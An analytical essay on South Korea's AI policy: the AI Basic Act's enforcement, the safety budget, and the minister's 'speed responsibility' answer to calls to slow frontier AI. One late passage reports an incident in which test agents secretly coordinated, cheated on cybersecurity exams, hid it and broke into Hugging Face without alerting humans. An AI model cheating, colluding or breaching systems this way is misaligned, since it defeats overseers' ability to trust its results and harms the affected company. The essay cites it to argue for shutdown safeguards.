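Such testing would need money. Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained figures showing that the ministry planned to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, against more than 6 trillion won on performance and infrastructure, as Park Jong-jin (박, 2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. A ratio of 224 to 1 is hard to reconcile with a policy of strengthening safeguards as fast as AI develops, even though some gap is to be expected because chips cost far more than safety researchers.

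### How Bae put the Act into force

Bae inherited an argument about whether to delay the law. In April 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jung-a had proposed putting off its regulatory provisions for three years. At his confirmation hearing, Bae made the milder suggestion of postponing the fines. He also told the hearing that the Act needed revising because it was "mainly focused on industrial promotion", The Asia Business Daily reported. These two remarks are in tension, and in office he has mostly acted on the suggestion to postpone fines. His inaugural speech left open whether any provisions would be delayed, according to *South Korea's new science minister pledges faster, stronger push for AI development* (Yoo, 2025).

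The ministry presented its draft rules on 8 September 2025, after 74 meetings to collect opinions. An official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations", as Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The draft introduced a guidance period of unspecified length before any fines.

Public consultation on the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. In the press release opening the consultation, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, to give companies time to prepare. Bae called the decree an "institutional cornerstone" of Korea's bid to become a top-three AI power. He promised it would serve both of the Act's aims, industrial growth and public trust, but he stressed competitiveness.

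The comments centred on five issues, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025): who counts as an AI business, transparency, safety, how to confirm that a system is high-impact, and what its provider must then do. The ministry made only minor changes. It also refused to suspend the duties, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

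The grace period covers investigations as well as fines. The ministry makes exceptions only for serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That description fits the enforcement but not the law, because companies have had to comply since January, and a business customer can insist on compliance even while the ministry does not.

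Some preparations were late or incomplete. Lee notes that the ministry missed its target of publishing a draft decree by the end of June 2025, before Bae took office. When she wrote in July 2026, a year into his term, the AI Policy Center that the Act provides for did not yet exist, and she found the definition of high-impact AI still unclear.

### Objections from both sides

Start-ups complain that the law is vague and costly to follow. In December 2025 the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98% did not feel ready to comply. A five-person firm has the same duties as a conglomerate, and small firms rarely have lawyers to interpret them. ITIF would replace much of the paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable targets that each ministry sets for its own field.

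The ministry has responded by helping companies comply while leaving most of the rules as they are. It opened a help desk, and in 2025 it promised to pay part of the cost of certification and impact assessments. Cho Byeo-ri of Electronic Times reported that by September 2026 the help desk had received 461 online questions, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system is high-impact. The ministry thinks hardly any systems are high-impact, but companies evidently cannot tell that from the text. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant impact" is, and that a binding law or decree should define it.

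Companies also object to having to give a visible or spoken notice even when they use an invisible watermark. Park writes that the ministry added this requirement because the chair of the Assembly's science committee told it to.

Civil-society groups think the Act requires too little. The day after it took effect, four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, said in a statement that the Act ignored citizens' safety and rights. They want bans on some uses of AI, as in the EU. The National Human Rights Commission had opposed postponing the rules and warned that the decree was unclear enough to leave loopholes. The low fines and the grace period add to the impression that companies can ignore the law.

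The government's own advisers agree with these groups on one point, that the Act should protect affected people and not just users. In its national action plan, finalised in February 2026, the strategy committee told Bae's ministry to amend the Act to do this, and to make clear which duties belong to developers, distributors and the businesses that use their systems. The ministry planned a task force from that month to review the Act and its guidelines, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Extending protection to affected people is the most important change the Act needs, and the ministry cannot make it properly by decree, because the word "user" is in the law itself.

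Other changes have come faster. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, and the government has had to do more for people who have trouble using AI. The draft decree included job seekers and farmers in this group, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Another amendment, approved in October, requires state-funded projects to share their AI training data through a public hub, Lee Kyung-tae of Newspim reported. These amendments may be useful, but they don't help the patient or the job applicant.

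Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security, which could cover dangerous models below the compute threshold. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents are allowed to do. A third would classify AI as high-impact if it assigns work to employees or manages them. A fourth would have developers add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content and service companies add visible ones, which would settle much of the confusion about labelling.

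On 6 November the government adopted a framework that puts the Act at the centre of all AI legislation. Ministries are to rely on it and on existing laws first, and to write separate laws only for gaps such as defence, Seoul Shinmun reported. Ha Jung-woo, the strategy committee's vice chair, said this would make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, according to Cho. The framework should reduce duplication, but it also makes the Act's flaws more serious, because other ministries will use its definitions.

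The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027. Lee argues against extending it and proposes that Korea phase in enforcement, as the EU planned to, and raise the fines. That would suit both sides better than another blanket delay. The ministry could start by enforcing the notice requirement, which is easy to meet, and hold off on the high-impact duties until companies can tell whether those duties apply to them.

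## Speed responsibility: his answer to calls to slow AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that investing in ways to prevent harm was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. He warned of loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He was not asking for a halt, and expected that progress would "still seem fast". Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the idea of slowing down.

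Bae answered on social media four days later. In a post titled "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility", he wrote that Korea could not risk slowing down now, as Ahn Se-jun reported.

### What the term means

Bae compared his policy to driving, saying Korea should press the accelerator boldly in research and industrial use and have brakes that work when there is danger. He wrote that "Speed is competitiveness and safety is sustainability", and that a country does not have to choose between them. In his view, the faster AI develops, the faster the government must prepare technical and legal safeguards.

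Bae opposes a slowdown for Korea but accepts regulation. His ministry enforces a general AI law, and the post lists preparations for carrying it out among the work he will continue. Zhao Hao of Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service, placed him close to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who think careful companies can carry on without new laws. That comparison is accurate about the pace of development but misleading about his position on the law.

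Bae wrote in his post that he was not arguing for speed at any cost, and Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that he urged caution about unlimited acceleration. But he emphasized going faster. Park Jong-jin (박, 2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*, read the post as making faster development official policy.

Despite their different slogans, Bae and Amodei both want safeguards to keep up with what AI can do. Amodei would do this by slowing AI down, while Bae would speed up the safeguards. So they disagree about whether a government or a company can speed up safeguards whenever it needs to.

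### Why he thinks Korea cannot wait

Bae's argument starts from the gap between countries with frontier AI close to AGI and countries without it, which he wrote would spread to industry, the economy and national security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He also wants Korea to move beyond language models to models that interpret images and act on them, for use in factories and other workplaces.

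Bae had already told a ministry meeting on 27 August that the arrival of AGI was only a matter of time. Nam Hyuk-woo's *배경훈 부총리 "2027년까지 AI 승부 봐야"…세계 1·2위급 성과 목표* (남, 2026) reports that Bae called 2027 the year Korea must prove it can compete, and said that a country that failed in AI could fail in every industry. He wanted Korean models to compete with the best one or two in the world.

Bae went further in another post on 6 October. Park Jong-jin reported that he wrote that Korea should be able to lead AI development while considering even the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. A week earlier, President Trump had ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents. Lee Min-hyung (2026) reported in *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* that Bae used the term at a parliamentary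 audit on the day of his post, while describing American ambitions, and that his ministry then had to explain that Korea had no plans to adopt it.

Bae's refusal is only about vocabulary. He told the audit that the American push was several times more ambitious than Korea's first targets, and gave it as one reason for the frontier project. It cannot have been an original reason, because he was already arguing for the project in July, but his citing it shows how he reacts when another country raises its aims.

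The security half of his argument is stronger, since a country with weaker AI than its attackers is at a disadvantage. The industrial half depends on foreign suppliers cutting Korea off, because until they do, a Korean shipbuilder can buy an American model. Bae said on 25 November that a country's competitiveness would depend not only on how intelligent its AI is but also on how safely it turns AI's independent decisions into economic value, according to Yeon Ji-an of Financial News. A country using a foreign model could still do the second of these well.

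If he is right that AGI is close and 2027 is the deciding year, Korea has about a year to prepare safeguards too.

### The follower's exemption

Bae wrote that a leading country adjusting its speed is "completely different" from a country slowing down while it is still catching up. This is the most original part of the post, and it has considerable merit, because if everyone slowed down equally, the present leaders would keep their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants the slowdown, is winning the race and preparing to go public.

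The Korea Herald's *AI acceleration* (2026), an editorial published hours before Bae's post, took Amodei's warning seriously but still reached much the same view of Korea's position. The newspaper argued that slowing Korea's own effort "would turn caution into dependency", and it doubted that a worldwide slowdown was possible. Trump had rejected a mandatory one because he wants to stay ahead of China, and Beijing had called the warnings "fearmongering". The editorial compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off holding back, but neither dares to go first.

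Bae's exemption for countries that are behind has no obvious limit. China also trails the United States, though only slightly on the Intelligence Index, so by Bae's reasoning it may keep accelerating. American companies would then have to slow down alone, and they would surely speed up again once Chinese models caught up, leaving nobody slowing down.

Capability would be a better test than rank. A model that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous even if two better models exist elsewhere. Under a capability test, Korea would lose its exemption once its models became dangerous enough, regardless of who was ahead. Bae wants Korea to compete with the best, so he should be willing to say when it would accept the same limits as the leaders.

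For now, a limit on the most capable models would hardly affect Korea, whose best model is still well behind the leaders. If the American laboratories stopped where they are, Korean companies could keep working at full speed and the gap would shrink. Bae could therefore have welcomed a slowdown by the leaders while refusing one for Korea, and Korea would have benefited.

But this depends on how the limit works. A cap on how fast models may improve would hurt a follower most, because it has to improve faster than the leader to catch up. A cap on training compute could apply to the frontier project.

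Korea also has money at stake. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make memory chips for AI data centres, and Zhao notes that Korea is among the main beneficiaries of the building boom. A slowdown would probably reduce the two companies' orders. But the leading laboratories' suppliers depend on these chips, which gives Korea some influence it could use to ask for a say in how countries check one another's models.

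Bae's comparison of frontier models to nuclear weapons conflicts with his exemption. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the followers promised not to build any. Bae may well fear that the leading AI states will similarly decide that latecomers are the danger. That would be a reason for Korea to hurry, but not for anyone else to trust what it builds. The Korea Herald adds that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because developers can update software quickly and inspectors would need access that companies and governments are unlikely to give.

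### The brakes

In the post, Bae does not say who would slow or stop development, or what sign of danger would lead them to do so. Korea's existing legal check is the AI Basic Act, but its safety duty does not yet cover any Korean model and does not require developers to set a level of risk at which they would stop. Bae holds the power to order a company to suspend a service, and his ministry also pays for the models.

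Some safeguards improve quickly with more money. The government could hire more testers, monitor more systems and train more security staff, but the small sum Bae's ministry planned for safety in 2027 suggests it is not trying very hard. Other safeguards depend on research, such as finding out why a model deceives its users and how to stop it, and nobody can promise a result by a given date. That uncertainty is the best argument for Amodei's approach, and Bae does not answer it in his post.

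At a seminar on 1 October, the National AI Strategy Committee also rejected a slowdown and called instead for faster improvements in verification and control, Park Jong-jin reported. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice chair, said that safe frontier AI was a necessity for Korea.

According to Seo Hyo-bin, Upstage chief executive Kim Sung-hoon told the seminar that Korea should first obtain self-improving AI, and only then consider safeguards and a slower pace in line with the rest of the world. Upstage is one of the three companies left in the foundation-model project, so it gains directly from continued state support. Kim's proposal contradicts speed responsibility, which calls for safeguards to arrive along with the capability. Delaying safeguards is most dangerous with self-improving AI, because people might have very little time to add them afterwards.

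Other speakers were more worried about the risks. Choi Dae-sun, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the law's two categories, high-impact AI and models above a computing threshold, could not adequately manage models with such broad uses and hard-to-predict behaviour. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to assess and control dangerous models independently. Lee's point partly supports Bae, because people who have built a large model are likely to be better at testing one. Giving independent evaluators the same access as a company's employees, as the Korea Herald suggested, would also help, and Korea could begin with the companies it funds.

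Park Ji-hwan, the chief executive of the Korean company Think for BL, had a different idea. He told Kim Dong-won that research should continue, but that society should decide separately how far to use its results. This fits Bae's driving comparison well, with the accelerator for research and the brake for use. Park's approach would work for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, which do no harm until somebody uses them.

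It would not have stopped the most alarming incident of 2026, which happened during testing. In July OpenAI gave cybersecurity exams to thousands of AI agents that had no internet access. *Why AI needs more time* (McKinney and Haggard, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000. They worked out the answers to their tests and organised to hide the cheating. About 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they believed it held information that would help them cover their tracks. None of them alerted a human. Any means of stopping dangerous AI therefore has to work inside the laboratory, before there is a product to regulate.

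### Security as a test case

Bae has applied his approach most directly to cybersecurity. In July he announced a Korean AI model for finding software vulnerabilities, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well a general model could do this. The plan is to train existing Korean models further on security data and examples of weaknesses. Lee Gyu-lee reported that Bae wanted the public sector to start using the model before the end of 2026, and that the government would consider offering it to private companies later that year or early in 2027.

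This is a sensible project because it gives defenders a model soon, without waiting for the frontier project. It will presumably find fewer weaknesses than Mythos, since Bae said a Korean model of that class would need far more computing power. Defenders have an advantage because they can give the model their own source code. But attackers could also find weaknesses with it, so the government will need to control who can use it, especially once private companies have access.

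Bae has been slower to respond to cheating in exams, where the safeguards came after the harm. After a controversy over the university entrance exam in November, he said that a government task force was working on immediate measures for tests that month and the next, and on longer-term measures, Ahn Se-jun reported. The ideas included blocking radio signals, once the government had checked that this was safe, and reviewing how it certifies electronic devices from abroad. He admitted, probably rightly, that one set of measures would not solve the problem and that schools and universities would also have to rethink how they teach.

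### Loss of control

The risks Bae listed in September were the investment race between leading AI companies, how developers obtain and use data, the unpredictable dangers of high-impact AI, and the dispute over distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). He also called for safeguards against deepfakes, cyberattacks, the loss of personal data and changes to employment. Most of these involve people misusing AI or suffering from its side effects. He did not list people losing control of AI systems, the danger Amodei put first.

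The phrase "unpredictable dangers" could include it. But "high-impact AI" is also a legal term in Korea, and Bae's ministry interprets that term narrowly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would be hard to classify as high-impact AI under that interpretation.

Bae came closer to the subject on 25 November, at a ministry meeting about AI that plans, decides and acts by itself. He cited a forecast that by 2029, 60% of the world's 2,000 largest companies would run most of their processes with AI first, and promised to prepare for the changes this would bring to industry and society. He said it was important for Korea to become competitive in every field of AI, spread its use and, "on that basis", build a comprehensive response to threats. In September he had wanted speed and safeguards together, but here the safeguards seem to come second, even though he expects AI to spread through every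 industry within about three years.

Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, suggested two more definite ideas at that meeting, licences for people who research and develop AI and AI liability insurance. A licence would let the state check developers before they start work, but it could burden start-ups heavily and is hard to apply to models that hundreds of people build together. Insurance would give some control over the pace of development to a company that gains nothing from speed, because an insurer can charge more for a risky system or refuse to cover it. That could work well for factory robots, whose accidents are limited and common enough to price. But no insurer could pay for the damage if AI agents took over much of the internet. McKinney and Haggard say Amodei thinks a more capable version of the July group could do that within a year. Bae said he would try to reflect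 the meeting's suggestions in policy but did not commit to either idea.

Neither idea includes a duty to stop. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers withhold it at signs of trouble, either by choice or because the law requires it. The Act does not require this, so developers in Korea would have to do it by choice.

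*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Korea can ask for more from the companies it pays, whether or not it is a party to the Call. The ministry has not yet opened the frontier project to bidders, so it could still make funding conditional on a tested shutdown procedure and a stated level of danger at which to use it.
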